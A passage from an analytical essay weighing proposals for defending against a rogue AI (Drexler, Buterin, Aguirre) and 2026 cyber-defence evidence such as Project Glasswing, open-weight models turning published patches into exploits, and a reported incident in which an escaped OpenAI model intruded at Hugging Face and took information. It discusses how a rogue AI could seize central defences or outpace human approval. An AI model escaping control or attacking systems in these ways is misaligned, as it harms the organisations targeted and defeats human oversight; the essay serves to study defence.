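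The plan needs extensive surveillance and an institution that everyone trusts to carry it out. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch and accepts that it raises more questions than it answers. He also expects that AI services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, or help people with bad intentions.

Buterin wants less surveillance and less central control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes a philosophy of speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that harm them, in a decentralised and democratic way. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he writes that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". LeCun's guard is the second kind of defence, and Buterin worries that a powerful AI could take over a central system of that kind and use it to attack.

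His best-developed example is disease. He estimates that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne infections fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening their immune systems could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 others, they would instead infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. None of these measures requires knowing who made the disease or how intelligent they were. Even a partial defence could help, because a powerful AI might not risk an attack that would probably leave many people alive and able to respond.

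Buterin lists three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. To meet the third condition, he proposes that people have loyal AI assistants running on their own devices, which would help them resist manipulation even if the hostile AI were slightly more capable.

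Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also thought that armour was sometimes impractical, and gave the example that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. But both men agreed that relying on one dominant AI would be dangerous. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so although his plan does not need a guard that can win a fight, it does need resources to be roughly balanced.

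In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would rather prevent a fight between machines. He argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence, so people should build powerful tools that lack at least one of these. For example, a protein model is intelligent but narrow, and a general assistant can wait for human approval before it acts. Aguirre thinks such tools could also provide defence.

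Giving up any of the three would weaken a guard. It may miss an unfamiliar attack if it lacks generality, and it has to wait for people if it lacks autonomy. If a human took ten minutes to approve each action, a rogue machine thinking 10,000 times faster than a person could do the equivalent of about 69 days of human thinking during each wait. People could approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting a server that starts copying itself, but only those simple enough to predict.

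LeCun's argument may gain more from Aguirre's other proposals than from his tools. Aguirre wants governments to set hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and to enforce them partly through security features in the chips. Since the guard's chances depend mostly on how its resources compare with the rogue's, limiting the computing power a rogue could legally have and physically use would help more than making the guard cleverer. This would work only if the limits covered every large supply of chips, including governments' own.

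### Cyber defence in 2026

Computer security is a partial test of these ideas, because attackers and defenders both use AI. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. This partly answers Yudkowsky, since a company did give defenders a powerful new tool early.

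Glasswing offers little support for the idea that the best defender is a specialist, because Anthropic used a general model, Mythos Preview, when it wanted to protect critical software quickly. Specialised tools do exist. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions Antares, a family of models that Cisco released for finding flaws in code.

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) follows Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has found in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse:

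| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In those eight weeks, Anthropic added almost 800 findings for every new fix. Some of the findings were of little use. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and that six were minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

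VulnCheck, a security company, presents this as a failure, but the figures leave out much of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they cover only open-source software, so they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Even so, Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

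The example with 100 flaws shows why a defender must repair flaws as well as find them. If an attacker finds half the flaws and the defender repairs 90%, the attacker has an average of 5 left to use. If the defender finds 90% but repairs only 1%, the attacker has almost 50. A more intelligent guard would not help much if the delay came from volunteers who had to check each report, write a repair and persuade people to install it. An AI could do more of this work, but people would have to trust it to change their software.

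Even a good repair can help an attacker. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a Firefox repair and its delivery to users. The researchers gave published repairs to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. A defender in this position has to write a repair and deliver it to millions of computers before someone uses it to build an attack.

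Open-weight models matter because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. While these models lag behind the strongest closed ones, only defenders have the best tools, or at least attackers have to get past safeguards to use them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested two open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including one on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulations had no active defenders, so they do not measure how the models would perform against a target that fights back.

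In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured a cybersecurity gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on general benchmarks in December. The measures differ, but defenders seem to have a somewhat longer lead in security than in AI generally.

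Half a year is more useful to a large company that can repair its own software and send updates automatically than to a hospital with old equipment and two technicians. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes a flood of serious vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" and reports that emergency security teams were under strain. He took the extra effort as a sign that the system was working, but expected the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time.

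The delay protects people only from attackers who have to wait for an open-weight model. It gives no protection if the strongest model goes rogue, because the rogue then has the same lead as the defenders. This is a problem for using Glasswing as an example of a guard. Mythos 5, a later model from the same family as Mythos Preview, was responsible for most of the attacks on real people and organisations during AISI's hacking exercise.

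The 2026 incident at Hugging Face came closer to a fight between a guard and a rogue. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped model. GLM-5.2 was a general model and, by AISI's measurements, months behind the frontier, so it was not specialised, as LeCun's argument requires, and probably not as strong as the intruder. It was still useful, although the intruder took some information. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.
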